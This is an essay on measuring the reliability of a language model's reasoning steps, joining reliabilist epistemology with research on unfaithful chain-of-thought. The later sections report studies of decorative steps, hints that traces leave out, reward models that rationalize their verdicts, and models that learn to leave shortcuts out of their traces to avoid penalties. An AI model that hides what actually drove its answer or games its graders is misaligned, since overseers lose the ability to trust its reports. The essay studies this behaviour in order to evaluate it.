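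She could also classify A's step by the method A used, which was to weigh the rarity of the disease against the test's error rates and write down the more likely diagnosis. In the second clinic, that method gives "ill".

| Kind of inference | 1% ill | 20% ill | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive, so not ill" | 84.6% | 18.2% | 32.1% |
| "Positive, so ill" | 15.4% | 81.8% | 67.9% |
| Work out the odds, then write the likelier diagnosis | 84.6% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

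A's step fits both the top row and the bottom row, whether the figures cover one clinic or both. If the grader uses the pooled figures and sorts steps by their wording, B's careless step gets more than twice A's mark.

### What a solution has to do

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) contains the best-known version of this difficulty. Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. She forms her belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Because the window pane is solid, she also forms it by identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually impossible. Until reliabilists say which kind of process counts, their theory doesn't settle whether Smith's belief, or anyone's, is justified.

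Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It has to be a general rule, not a choice made case by case. Someone who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and decides which type is suitable after seeing the winners, has explained nothing. The success rates also have to match, at least roughly, how justified the beliefs are. Finally, the rule must not depend on a rival theory. A reliabilist could get sensible verdicts by recognizing just two kinds, beliefs based on adequate evidence and beliefs based on inadequate evidence, but that would be evidentialism under another name. Similarly, if a mark sheet lists "sound deduction" and "unsound deduction" among the kinds of step, the first will have an excellent record, but only because the grader judged each step before classifying it.

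Everyday kinds tend to be too broad. Smith can tell at a glance that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has, so beliefs formed "at a glance" aren't all equally justified.

Very narrow kinds also fail. Jones identifies trees by numerology. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, his "tree number", and gets nine. He concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves have exactly that look, and the kind includes only beliefs caused by it, then beliefs of that kind are always true and Jones counts as being as reliable as an expert. If the kind is narrow enough to fix the conclusion, every belief in a mathematical truth also counts as perfectly reliable, as with the answer to the question about Tyrion's masks.

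Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Reliabilists have kept trying.

### Sorting by procedure

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons draws on psychology for his rule that two beliefs come from the same kind of process if the same step-by-step procedure, or *algorithm*, produced them under the same *parameters*. A parameter is a general condition that affects how the procedure runs in a lawlike way. Attention, drunkenness and the contrast of an image are parameters, but the day of the week isn't.

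A person can multiply by looking the answer up in a memorized table, by repeated addition, or digit by digit as children learn at school. These are three algorithms for one task. Lyons also imagines someone who "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. This person gets 2 × 2 right, but the belief is unjustified because adding gives the wrong product for almost every other pair of numbers.

A critic could still split any algorithm in two by subject matter, for example into one for dogs and one for cats. Lyons's test is whether brain damage could remove one ability and leave the other. If it couldn't, both abilities use the same algorithm. A birdwatcher may use one method for all birds and, without knowing it, identify some species much more reliably than others. Lyons accepts that, on his view, her beliefs about all the species are equally justified in at least some such cases, though some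 reliabilists disagree.

Lyons's rule correctly puts A's step in the bottom row of the table. It also exposes a problem with most lists of step types, though applying it to language models is an inference. Lyons holds that "hasty generalization" names a task, not a process, because different people can carry it out by different algorithms. The same is presumably true of a grader's labels, such as "case analysis" or "unit conversion". A model may convert miles to kilometres by calculation in one trace and from memory in another, so recording both under "unit conversion" will mix two success rates.

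Researchers could in principle apply something like Lyons's test directly, because they can disable parts of a network and see which abilities disappear together. A grader who can't do that can still record conditions likely to matter, such as the number of digits in a multiplication or the length of the trace before the step.

### Sorting by statistics

In 2004 James Beebe proposed letting the success rates themselves pick out the kind. He starts with all the cases in which thinkers of the same basic design solve the same type of problem with the same algorithm. He then splits this class $T$ by any factor $C$ that changes the chance of a true belief:

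$$P(\text{true}\mid T\text{ and }C)\neq P(\text{true}\mid T)$$

Lighting affects whether people recognize trees correctly, so it splits the class, but the day of the week presumably doesn't. The relevant kind is the broadest class that can't be split further by any factor that affects accuracy.

Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that Beebe's rule keeps splitting classes until the beliefs in each are all true or all false. A's inference was right for 495 patients and wrong for 90. Being one of the 495 is itself a factor that raises the chance of a true belief from 84.6% to 100%, so the rule requires a split there. The same is true of any class that contains both true and false beliefs. Every true belief therefore ends up in a perfectly reliable kind and every false one in a perfectly unreliable kind, so a grader who followed the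 rule would just be marking steps by whether their conclusions were true.

Dutant and Olsson try several repairs:

- Count a factor only if it moves the rate across the line between unreliable and reliable. This doesn't help, because the true beliefs in an unreliable class have a rate of 100%, which is over the line.
- Count a factor only if it changes the rate by some minimum, such as 20 percentage points. A's wrong conclusions have a rate of 0%, which is 84.6 points away. Any minimum below 50 points fails like this, since every rate is at least 50 points from either 0% or 100%.
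- Ban factors that refer to whether the belief is true. This blocks the proof but lets in others that are nearly as bad. Take a man who calls every tree with big leaves a maple. He is mostly right when there are maples around, so "maples nearby" counts as a factor, and his ignorant guess comes out as reliable.

Dutant and Olsson attribute the problem to what the rule is meant to find, which is the probability that a particular belief is true in its particular circumstances. That probability can be high even for someone who reasons badly, if the circumstances happen to be favorable.

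A process reward model trained on labels of "correct" and "incorrect" does something similar, since it can use any feature of the text that helps predict the label. This design is sensible for deciding whether to rely on a step, but poor for finding out whether the step is a good kind of inference. A step may score highly only because the problem resembles familiar ones where even careless reasoning works.

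### Agreement about kinds

Reliabilists might not need a rule for classifying belief-forming processes if people already classify them in the same way. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, Olsson (2011) argues that part of the dispute is empirical. As he reads them, Conee and Feldman expect people to agree about which beliefs are justified but to disagree about which ones a reliable process produced, since nobody has told them how to classify the processes. Olsson thinks findings in cognitive psychology suggest that people would agree about reliability too, but that only experiments can settle the question.

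Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, outlines an experiment in which two groups would watch the same twenty or so film clips of people coming to believe things. One group would say which beliefs are justified, and the other would say which ones people acquired in a reliable way. Matching answers would support reliabilism as an account of the ordinary concept of justification. If people in the first group agreed with each other but those in the second gave scattered answers, Conee and Feldman would be right.

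Martin Jönsson published three experiments in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). In two of them, people chose their own names for ways of forming beliefs. The results support a "basic level" of names, or default level of detail, much as people usually say "dog" rather than "animal" or "spaniel". The basic-level names for ways of forming beliefs are broad, such as "seeing", "hearing" and "remembering".

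Such agreement would help a labelling project, because annotators who sort steps the same way produce consistent records. A developer could check for it by asking annotators to name each step's kind in their own words before giving them a list. But people can agree on an unhelpful kind. If everyone files A's and B's inferences under "diagnosing from a test", both inferences will get the same mark. Lyons makes the related point that a theory of how people judge justification isn't yet a theory of what makes beliefs justified.

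### Whether everyone has the problem

Juan Comesaña and Michael Bishop reply to Conee and Feldman that the generality problem isn't peculiar to reliabilism, though Lyons notes that they mean different things by this. Comesaña means that every theory, including evidentialism, needs an account of what a belief is based on, and he uses that account to pick out the kind of process. Bishop means that every theory has to make sense of people who reason, "I formed this belief by a reliable process, so it is true," and anyone who reasons this way has to choose a kind of process. For example, a doctor who trusts a thermometer because thermometers are accurate has to decide whether to count thermometers left in the sun.

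Bishop's point applies to internalist graders too. They can judge most steps from the page, but when a step relies on an instrument, on memory or on a system that nobody can follow, they need a track record and must decide what to count. Their position is still easier than the reliabilist's, because an evidentialist who knows all the figures for A's step can treat each as evidence and give most weight to the one from A's clinic. A reliabilist needs one of those figures to be the rate that makes the belief justified.

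The number of records also limits how finely a grader can sort steps into kinds. If she has marked 1,000 steps and 90% were right, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If she divides them equally among 50 kinds, each kind has only 20 steps and the margin grows to about 13 points, which is too wide to tell a good kind from a mediocre one.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Choosing a kind also means choosing how much reasoning counts as one step. Lyons distinguishes two questions: which beliefs come from the same process, and how far back in time a process extends. He tries to answer only the first, but a grader has to answer both.

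Take a trace with 20 small operations, each of which has a 97% chance of being right if everything before it was right. The success rate per step depends on where she cuts:

| Operations in each step | Number of steps | Chance that a step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 97% |
| 5 | 4 | 86% |
| 20 | 1 | 54% |

With a pass mark of 90%, the trace passes at every step in the first row and fails in the other two, although the text is the same in all three. A model that tends to write long steps will therefore look less reliable than an equally good model that writes short ones.

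Where a grader divides the reasoning into steps also determines what counts as a premise. When A misreads a base rate of 1% as 10% and then calculates a 67% chance of illness, a grader who treats this as one step records a false conclusion drawn from a correct chart. If she divides it after the misreading, only the reading is a failure. The calculation starts from a false premise, so it doesn't count toward conditional reliability. Similarly, if a model writes "7 × 8 = 54. No, 56", the grader could record one correct step or a mistake followed by a correct step.

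A reasonable rule is to end a step wherever the trace states something that a later line uses. The misread base rate is then its own step, and the slip about 54 stays inside the step that corrects it. The rule depends only on how the lines of the trace connect, so a grader can apply it before she knows which lines are true. That should keep her from moving a boundary to keep a verdict she likes.

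### Which cases count

After settling the kind and the boundaries, the grader still has to choose a range of cases over which to measure reliability. Reliabilists have mostly counted every use of a process, at least in the actual world. One argument for a narrower range comes from AI systems.

Suppose someone can't see a photograph and believes whatever an image classifier reports about it. Over all possible inputs the classifier is very unreliable, because most arrangements of pixels are meaningless static and it will name some object anyway. It can be nearly as bad with recognizable objects. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues rotated computer models of vehicles and other familiar things, and a leading classifier got 97% of the possible poses wrong, in one case mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet people do seem to get justified beliefs from such systems when the photographs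 are ordinary. If so, justification must depend on reliability over inputs similar to the actual one, for beliefs with similar content.

A person who believes the classifier does the same thing whatever the picture shows, so by Lyons's rule all these beliefs belong to one kind. "Believing the classifier about upright buses" is therefore not a separate kind of process, and the restriction to upright buses has to come from the range.

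The choice of range can greatly change the result. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. One program was right about nearly all lighter-skinned men but only about 65% of darker-skinned women. Its average over equal numbers of each would be about 82%, which is far from its accuracy on either group.

The word "similar" is the weak point, because any two cases are similar in some respects and not in others. If the range could shrink to a single problem, adding would count as a reliable way to work out 2 × 2. The range therefore needs a minimum size, and the grader has to set it without looking at the success rates. For A's step, the natural range is clinics where the disease is about as rare, which gives 84.6%. For a step in a model's trace, she might use problems of similar length, subject and difficulty. The choice takes judgment,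 but she can state it so that other people can test whether a different range would change the mark.

### Which period counts

Success rates also change over time. In *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, Frise (2017) gives the example of storm forecasting, which improved with better instruments and may get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. He complains that reliabilists rarely say which period determines whether a process is reliable, and he sets out five possibilities.

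To see how they differ, suppose that a model writes 100 steps of some kind each month. It gets 60 right in the first month, 80 in the second and 95 in the third. Then an update goes badly and it gets 50 right in the fourth. With a pass mark of 75%, this is how a step from the end of the third month would fare:

| What has to reach 75% | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The running total at every point from the start | 60% after one month | Fail |
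| The total at one chosen time, here the end of month four | 71% | Fail |
| The rate over one fixed period, here months two and three | 88% | Pass |
| The total so far | 78% | Pass |
| The rate around the time of the step, here month three | 95% | Pass |

Frise rejects all five. If the reliability of perception depends on everything people will ever believe, it depends on whether billions of them will one day live in machines that feed them false experiences. Someone who accepted reliabilism and was sure that perception justifies beliefs could then deduce, without investigating, that this will never happen. Frise finds it absurd that anyone could learn about the future this way. Measuring reliability only over a short period around the present would limit what anyone could deduce about distant times, but he considers it arbitrary to fix one such period for everybody.

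He also points out that some kinds will be right at the threshold for reliability. One more true belief then makes the whole kind reliable, so a belief can be justified partly because it happens to be true. A grader can avoid most of this problem by reporting the kind's success rate instead of a verdict, and by excluding the step she is marking from the calculation.

Frise's objections are a bigger problem for a theory of justification than for grading. A grader mainly wants to know about the steps that a model writes now, so she should prefer recent records and start new ones when the developers change the model. Even an unchanged model can become unreliable when the world changes. Before the pandemic, for example, some fraud detectors treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, and they became unreliable when many honest people started buying it.

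### Checking a gauge against itself

All these choices assume that someone can find out which steps were right. When nobody can, evaluators may be tempted to judge the system by its own output, as Roxanne judged her fuel gauge by its own readings.

Vogel used her case as an objection to reliabilism. If the gauge is in fact reliable, though she has never checked it, then every step in her reasoning is reliable, from looking at the display to generalizing over many readings. Simple reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*, and hardly anyone thinks it is a good way to test a gauge.

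A reliabilist can reply by choosing a different kind, such as Roxanne's routine applied to any gauge. That routine always ends in the verdict "reliable", so it is right only as often as the gauges are good. Whether her case refutes reliabilism therefore depends partly on how reliabilists solve the generality problem.

A simple calculation shows why the readings don't help her. Suppose that half of all gauges work perfectly and the other half show "full" or "empty" at random, and that the tank is full half the time. Any particular run of ten readings is then equally likely from a good gauge and from a bad one:

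$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{ten readings})=\frac{0.5\times0.5^{10}}{0.5\times0.5^{10}+0.5\times0.5^{10}}=0.5$$

If she checked the tank with a dipstick ten times and the gauge agreed every time, the probability that the gauge works would rise to 99.9%. A bad gauge would agree all ten times only about once in a thousand tries.

Michael Titelbaum thinks Roxanne's inquiry is flawed because its design makes it *no-lose*, meaning that it may end up supporting a claim but the investigator can tell beforehand that no result will count against it. This seems right about Roxanne, but it doesn't cover a slightly different case. Suppose she counts a blank display as a failure. The gauge can now fail her test, but the readings that do appear are still no evidence of their own accuracy.

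Jonathan Weisberg's diagnosis covers both versions. He proposes a principle called *No Feedback*. Roughly, if a person's premises don't make a claim probable by themselves, the conclusions she draws from them can't make it probable either. Roxanne's premises are the readings, which don't make it probable that the gauge is accurate. She can't make it probable by first inferring that the tank is full and then treating that conclusion as a new observation.

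A developer can put Titelbaum's and Weisberg's questions to any method of estimating a success rate without an answer key, though neither was writing about language models. She should ask whether the method could give an unfavorable result for the model, and whether it uses any information besides the model's own output.

### Borrowing a rate from tasks with answers

The developer can measure the rate on tasks with an answer key and assume that it carries over to tasks without one. Whether it does depends on which rate she uses. The 84.6% rate for "positive, so not ill" would be badly wrong at the clinic next door, where the true figure is 18.2%. The test's sensitivity and specificity are more likely to be the same in both places, and she can combine them with local information.

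Suppose that she has an automatic checker which, in mathematics, flags 90% of faulty steps and 5% of sound ones. She runs it on legal arguments, and it flags 22% of the steps. If the checker works equally well in law, the faulty share $x$ satisfies

$$0.90\,x+0.05\,(1-x)=0.22$$

which gives $x=0.20$. She has an estimate without a single marked legal step. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

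The estimate assumes that the checker works equally well in law. If it catches half of the faulty legal steps instead of 90%, the same 22% would mean that 38% of the steps are faulty, and she couldn't tell this from the flags alone. She needs some information from the new field, such as a few hundred legal steps marked by lawyers. Before paying for that, she could test the method on physics, where the answers are known, by predicting its rate from the rate for mathematics and seeing how far off she is. A large error would be a clear warning, but a small one would be encouraging only to the extent that law resembles physics.

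The reliability of some kinds of step should carry over to new settings better than that of others. A valid pattern of deduction leads from true premises to true conclusions in law as it does in algebra, although a model may apply it less accurately to long sentences than to symbols. How often an inference from symptoms to causes succeeds depends on which causes are common, so the developer has to estimate its reliability again for each setting.

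### Waiting for the outcome

Delayed outcomes are independent information because the system didn't produce them, and they can count against it. If Roxanne ran out of petrol with the gauge at "full", she would discover that the gauge was wrong. The main defects of delayed outcomes are that they come late and are too few. Measuring a success rate of about 85% to within 3 percentage points takes around 540 independent outcomes. A hundred forecasts about one election are closer to one independent outcome than to a hundred, since one surprise can make most of them wrong together. When forecasts take decades to resolve, the developers will have replaced the model long before the results are in.

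People also tend to see only some of the outcomes. A writes "not ill" for all 585 patients who test positive. If the clinic does biopsies only on patients diagnosed as "ill", nobody will find the 90 of them who have the disease, and A's record will look perfect. The clinic could correct this by doing biopsies on a random 100 of the 585, and would expect to find the disease in about 15. Likewise, a developer who wants an accurate record has to follow up a random sample of a model's judgments, including those that gave nobody a reason to act.

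An outcome also tests the final conclusion, not each step. If a ten-step forecast fails, any step may be at fault, or none. It helps to ask the model for intermediate predictions with their own dates. If its reasoning about an election assumes that inflation will be above 4% in March, the developer can check that step in April.

### Letting the model vouch for itself

The easiest method is to ask a model whether its own steps are right. If B rechecked the 585 positive results with the same habit of reading "positive" as "ill", B would confirm every diagnosis, though only 90 are correct. This is Roxanne's routine, and it would give B a success rate of 100% however many diagnoses were correct.

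Developers can do somewhat better by having the model answer each question twice from scratch and comparing the answers. The model can fail this test. When two answers to the same question conflict, at least one is wrong, so a model that contradicts itself on 20% of questions must be wrong in at least 10% of its answers. Agreement is weaker evidence, because it makes frequent random slips unlikely but doesn't rule out a consistent mistake, and B is perfectly consistent. Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may share many mistakes.

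Self-checking is more useful when it involves something outside the model's own judgment. If a model translates its proof into Lean, the proof can fail, because the program that checks it doesn't rely on the model's judgment. Developers can also place some trust in a model's verdicts on its own steps if they have compared those verdicts with an answer key and found that the model catches most of its mistakes. But this record comes from questions that people could check. A developer who uses the model's verdicts in a field where nobody can check them is again assuming that a rate measured elsewhere holds there, and she needs the same evidence for this as she would for any other checker.

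## Whether the written step is the real basis of the answer

A record of how often a model's written steps are right helps predict its next answers only if those answers depend on the steps. A language model may reach an answer in one way and write steps that suggest another, just as a person can believe something for one reason and give a different one when asked.

### Holding a belief for a reason

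Evidentialists need the basing relation to tell Turri's two jurors apart, because both jurors' beliefs fit the evidence equally well. Reliabilists need it to identify the process that produced each belief, which is inference from the evidence for the first juror and judging by looks for the second. But philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason.

The simplest account of basing is the causal one, on which a belief is based on a reason if the reason caused it. But Bondy (2017) points out in *Epistemic basing relation* that a reason can cause a belief without being its basis. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so startled that he spills hot tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his reason for it. Causal theorists therefore add that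 the reason must cause the belief in the right way, but they have had trouble saying what the right way is.

On a *doxastic* account, basing depends on whether the reason seems to the person to be a good one, much as in Boghossian's taking condition. This account gets the spilled tea case right, since seeing Sylvia doesn't seem to the man to be a reason to think his leg hurts. It has trouble with the second juror if he also thinks the evidence is a good reason but would believe in the defendant's guilt without it. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* combines the doxastic and causal accounts.

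In 1971 Keith Lehrer denied that a reason has to cause the belief based on it. He imagined a lawyer whose client is accused of a horrible murder. A complicated argument from the evidence shows that the client is innocent, but the crime upsets everyone too much for the argument to move them. The lawyer trusts tarot cards and believes his client is innocent because of a reading. He then works through the evidence and sees that it proves this, but only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought that the evidence still gives the lawyer knowledge of his client's innocence. If so, reliabilists are wrong to judge a belief by what produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports that philosophers have argued that reliabilism conflicts with the correct account of basing. Others reply that the lawyer doesn't know his client is innocent.

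A grader can leave that dispute open and still give the lawyer two marks, one for his argument and one for how he forms his beliefs. His argument is sound, and anyone who follows it can base her own belief on it. But the cards will also determine what he believes about his next client, so the argument is no reason to trust his next verdict.

Each account of basing suggests a way to test a model, though the right-hand column is an inference:

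| Account | A belief rests on a reason if | Test of a written step |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | the reason caused it in the right way | Alter the step and see how the answer changes |
| Counterfactual | the reason would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing | Spoil the other steps and see whether this one still leads to the answer |
| Dispositional | the person would revise it on losing the reason | Delete the step and ask again |
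| Doxastic | the reason seems to the person to be a good one | Ask the model whether the step supports the answer |
| Stated reasons | the person would cite the reason if asked | Ask the model for its reasons |

The last two tests are the easiest to run, but their results are more text from the same model, and Nagel's pizza example showed how unreliable such text can be. Most research has used the other three tests.

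### Changing a step to see what happens

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much individual steps affect a model's answer. They cut a trace off after a step, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. Then they slightly change the numbers in the step and repeat the measurement. They do all this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step after intact earlier steps, and $r$ and $r'$ are the same after altered ones, the step's *True-Thinking Score* is

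$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|p-p'|+|r-r'|\bigr)$$

The second comparison is for steps that the model could do without. Suppose the earlier steps already contain the result, so that altering a later step while they are intact lowers the probability only from 90% to 88%. When the earlier steps are spoiled, altering the later step lowers the probability from 40% to 10%. The step scores 0.16, mostly from the second comparison. That comparison is close to the counterfactual account and has the same weakness. It shows that the step could have produced the answer if the others had failed, but not that it did.

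Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones.

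They also trained a smaller model on 300 traces shortened in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its reasoning shrank by a third, from 732 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 488. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 66%, which is roughly the share that remained.

Some decorative steps are correct checks that a model writes out but ignores, giving an answer based on an earlier mistake. In such cases, Zhao and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it processed the check. At best, the model then gave the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The text of the check was the same with or without the added pattern, so a reader could not have told from the text whether the model would use the check.

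The figures for decorative steps may be too high, because the score depends on the model's confidence right after the step. An early calculation often matters only because later steps use it. If the model is still far from an answer at that point, its confidence is near zero whether the calculation is right or wrong, so the step scores low even though the answer depends on it. This could help explain why intermediate calculations make up most of the decorative steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal paths. The deletion experiment somewhat eases this concern, but a later line may repeat a number from a deleted one.

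The score also ignores the direction of the change, so it can't show whether the model used a step as a premise or the step merely disrupted its reasoning. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that would help, though there are no results yet. The tester changes one claim, leaves everything else alone, and writes down in advance how the answer should change. For example, a step might say there are 12 boxes, each holding 5 pens. If the tester changes 12 to 14, the answer should rise from 60 to 70. An answer of 70 is good evidence that the model used the number as a premise, while an answer of 31 shows only that the change had some effect.

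### Right answers after irrelevant traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task in which a program can check every line of a trace. They trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A\*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. Each line of a trace records one operation, such as adding a square to the list of squares to explore.

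For a second group of models, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the trace for a different maze. These models learned to write traces in the right format that had nothing to do with the maze in front of them. Not one of their correct paths came with a valid trace, yet they did better than the models trained on correct traces:

| Content of the 500,000 training examples | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Correct paths, mazes with random walls |
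|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Traces from other mazes and correct paths | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models in each column were tested on the same type of maze they were trained on. Models trained on shuffled traces usually did better on unfamiliar types too, with one small exception (52.6% against 54.0%).

The shuffled traces can't be reasons for the paths, because they describe other mazes. They still seem to help, since models that wrote no trace did far worse. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a possible explanation by distinguishing the tokens a model writes from their meaning to an English reader. A model calculates one token at a time, and the tokens it has already written can carry the state of the calculation forward even if they don't mean what they appear to mean. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York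 University in which even strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, compares traces to words that people mumble to jog their memory.

These results don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. One model may use its trace as a record of the search, while another may use the tokens in some other way. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled a small share of the traces, then recovered as they shuffled more. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness, but one would also expect the initial drop if models trained mostly on correct traces rely on them.

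Valmeekam and colleagues also point out that the models trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid trace. For mazes with random walls, only 81.1% of correct paths came with a valid trace. But the checker rejects a trace for a single invalid operation. If each trace has 500 operations, an error rate of about one in 2,400 operations would reduce the share of valid traces to 81%. An invalid trace may therefore be a nearly perfect account of the search.

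Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct paths then raised the accuracy of these models from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, accuracy also rose, but the share of valid traces hardly changed. So answers can improve while traces get worse, even when the reward ignores the traces.

### Hints the trace leaves out

Researchers can also add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C, and check whether the trace mentions it. They compare the model's answers with and without the hint. If the model switches to C with the hint, the hint probably influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is one of several studies that use this method. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of the findings, models may rely on hints without acknowledging them in their traces.

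A model that switches to C because of the professor's hint and then writes a derivation of C resembles Turri's second juror. The derivation may be sound, but the model would have given another answer without the hint.

Nwadike and colleagues report an objection by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that such tests confuse being a cause with being mentioned. A hint can influence an answer through the trace, for example by leading the model to try option C first and find a real argument for it. The steps would then be part of the basis, although the trace leaves out what prompted them. Zaman and Srivastava also find that traces look much more faithful under other measures. One of them, faithful@k, samples several traces and asks whether any of them mentions the hint. That is a generous measure. If each trace has a 20% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, the chance that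 at least one of 16 does is

$$1-0.8^{16}\approx 0.97$$

A grader with a single trace to mark still has a 20% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

### Newer models and imperfect traces

Most of these experiments used small or open models, and researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that the results may not carry over to the best commercial ones. Discussing work at Apple on reasoning models whose accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that earlier critical results came from a training quirk and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. But a model can stop failing puzzles without its traces becoming a better guide to how it solves them.

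Zhao and colleagues found fewer decorative steps in larger models, but Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, still wrote many. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the leading commercial models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw traces.

Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful but don't think this rules out grading them. They treat faithfulness as something to improve, and cite several training methods that make answers depend more on the written steps. They think validity bears more directly than faithfulness on whether a model can reason.

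They are right that imperfect traces can still be useful, since even in Zhao's worst case about 40% of the steps had a measurable effect. But their claim about validity is too strong. The lawyer's valid argument shows that he can follow an argument, but his verdicts come from the cards. To predict how a model will answer next time, a grader needs to know both that the model's steps are valid and that its answers depend on them.

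### What a step label certifies

A label for the soundness of a step leaves open whether the answer depends on it, so the same label can call for different responses:

| | Answer depends on the step | Answer doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step | Some evidence that similar answers will be right | The argument is usable, but it is weak evidence about the next answer |
| Faulty step | A fault that may lead to wrong answers later | A fault in the write-up, and correcting it may not change later answers |

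Only the bottom row matters to a mathematician who wants a proof, because she can check the argument and rely on it herself. A developer who trains a model on step labels also has to consider the columns. If she rewards a sound step that the answer doesn't depend on, the model may learn to write more sound steps without changing how it finds its answers.

A grader can estimate how many sound steps the answer doesn't depend on by running a causal test on a sample of the labelled steps. Suppose that 90% of a model's steps are sound, but altering a step changes the answer as expected for only half of the steps. If soundness and use are unrelated, only 45% of the steps are both sound and used, which is half of what the labels alone would suggest.

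### Reward models that rationalize

A model that grades other models can have the same fault. Developers increasingly use *generative reward models*, which compare two responses by writing out a list of criteria, a verdict on each criterion, and then a final choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when training rewards only the final choice. They compared the model's output with people's written feedback on the same responses, using another language model to match the criteria and score the verdicts:

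| Training | Correct final choice | Agreement with people's criteria | Correct verdicts on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked evaluations | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
| Then rewards for the final choice | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Then rewards for the choice, plus supervision of criteria and verdicts | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

In the middle row, the final choices improved while the reasons for them got worse. Chen and colleagues think the model learned to pick a winner from superficial features such as length or style and then wrote verdicts favouring it.

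Their remedy uses a second model, the *probe*, which is given the two responses and one criterion, but not the final choice. The reward model earns credit when its verdict on that criterion matches the probe's. A reward model that rates its chosen response better on every criterion therefore loses credit wherever the probe rates the other response better or the two equal. During training, the reward model is also guided by a good list of criteria. Without the probe's reward, only 56.45% of its verdicts were correct, so this guidance didn't fix the verdicts.

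The results fit the explanation that the reward model rationalizes, but they don't prove it, since carelessness can also make verdicts worse. Better verdicts don't prove that the model now bases its choice on them either. Compared with training on final choices alone, the full method improved the verdicts by 11.5 percentage points and the choices by only 1.75. If the choices depended strongly on the verdicts, one might expect the choices to improve more. A researcher could also test this causally by reversing several verdicts in the written evaluation and seeing whether the model reverses its choice.

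### Rewarding attention and hidden states

If the text is a poor guide to what produced the answer, a developer might try to reward the internal process directly. In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) built a small scorer that reads a model's *hidden states* (the lists of numbers it computes for each token) and *attention maps* (records of how much it draws on each earlier token). They prove that, in a long enough text, different attention patterns can produce the same output from a network layer. A grader who sees only the text may therefore give the same mark to different internal processes.

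They had a model attempt each problem several times and trained the scorer to rank solutions with correct answers above the others, and real attention maps above scrambled ones. They then added its score to the usual reward. On average, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 2.88 percentage points.

Some of that gain comes from very few questions. In one comparison, the average over four sets of problems rose from 52.62% to 55.97%. Half of that rise came from two questions in a set of 30, where the model solved eight instead of six. The average accuracy per attempt increased less, from 33.36% to 34.80%.

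The scorer picks up something besides correctness, since among solutions with right answers, its scores correlated at about 0.4 with another language model's ratings of the reasoning. But it learned from final answers, so a flawed positive counted as a good example. It rewards internal patterns that tend to accompany right answers, which is close to grading by value. A model can also learn to produce patterns that score well, just as it can learn to write text that a grader rates highly. Han and colleagues update the scorer during training as the model's attention patterns shift, which may limit this problem. Reliabilists might find internal signals more useful for sorting steps by the procedure behind them, as Lyons's rule requires, but this scorer isn't designed to do that.

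### Keeping the trace from the graders

Suppose a model sometimes uses a shortcut, such as guessing from the format of a question, and mentions it in the trace. If a grader penalizes the mention, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the trace. When the shortcut often leads to right answers, the model earns more reward by using it without mentioning it than by giving it up. Training may therefore change what the model writes more than how it reaches its answers.

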